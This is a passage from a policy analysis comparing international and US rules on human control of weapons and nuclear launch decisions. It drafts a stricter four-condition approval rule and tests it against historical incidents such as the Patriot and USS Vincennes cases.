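| Rule or proposal | Operative words | Must a person act? | Must he be able to judge? | Does a hurried approval satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
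| US section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions" | Yes, after the president decides | No | Yes |
| United States and China, 2024 | "human control over the decision" | Yes | Not stated | Yes, as the United States seems to understand it |
| France and United Kingdom | "informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes, including when assessing a warning | Not stated | Probably |
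| UN General Assembly, 2025 | "human control and oversight" | Yes | Not stated | Probably |
| US Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Not for each target | The design must allow it | Yes, if the department considers it appropriate |
| UN expert group, 2026 | "control and human judgment" | Not for each target | As far as the law of war requires | Disputed, and some approvals fall outside the text |
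| Red Cross proposal, 2026 | "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" | Yes, for attacks on people | Not under the proposed ban | Yes, because the ban would not apply |
| Robot arms control committee, 2014 | "sufficient time for deliberation" | Yes | Yes | No |

### Writing a stricter rule

A rule that "no one may attack a target until a person has approved the attack" would exclude mechanised responses, but an officer who approves whatever is on his screen would comply with it. A government that wants to exclude token approvals would have to require more than approval.

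The government could add that the person must have enough time. This is an improvement, but time is of little use to an operator who, like the Patriot crew, has almost nothing to examine except the machine's label. An inspector can use a clock to check a fixed minimum, such as the five seconds that one advocacy group wants Congress to require, but an operator can wait it out without looking at anything.

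The rule has to ask whether the person could have told a wrong target from a right one. It might read:

> No one may attack a target until a person has approved that attack. An approval counts only if it meets four conditions. First, the person had evidence, apart from the system's own conclusion, that would probably have looked different if the target had been unlawful or the warning false. Second, he had time to examine that evidence, given how many cases he had to review. Third, the weapon would not have fired if he had refused or failed to answer, and his superiors could not punish him for refusing in good faith. Fourth, in realistic tests under the same time limit, people with his training and equipment approved far fewer false cases than real ones.

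The Patriot crew would fail the first condition. By his own account, the officer in Gaza would fail the first if he had no other evidence and the second if he did. The captain of the USS Sides, who noticed the airliner's altitude and the absence of a fighter's radar signals, might well have passed. The fourth condition is needed because the other three can all appear to be met on paper. For example, the consoles on Captain Rogers's ship showed the correct altitude.

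Under this rule, a president could rarely launch on warning of a submarine attack, because he would have five minutes at most. For a land-based attack, the radar data might reach him in time, so he could meet the first condition and perhaps the second. To meet the fourth, he would have to take part in drills that simulated both false alarms and real attacks, and reject most of the false alarms. Winnefeld's delayed order, which the president could cancel if no warheads landed, would be easier to justify.

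A government that wants to keep its enemies uncertain whether it would launch on warning is unlikely to agree to such a rule. American diplomats would also correctly object that it outlaws the ship's gun. The rule therefore needs an exception for defences that fire at incoming missiles, shells or drones, in a place and for a period in which a person has judged that the defences are unlikely to hit anything else. The exception would have to be narrow. Commanders would also have to show that the system could distinguish permitted targets from everything else, since the battery that destroyed the American F-18 was in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles.

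With that exception, the rule is flexible about the amount of time, which is what defenders of the word "appropriate" say they want. But it is much harder to enforce than a rule that someone must press a button. An inspector can see whether a weapon requires a button press, but to check whether the approvals meet the second and fourth conditions, he would need the unit's caseload and test results, which armed forces usually keep secret.
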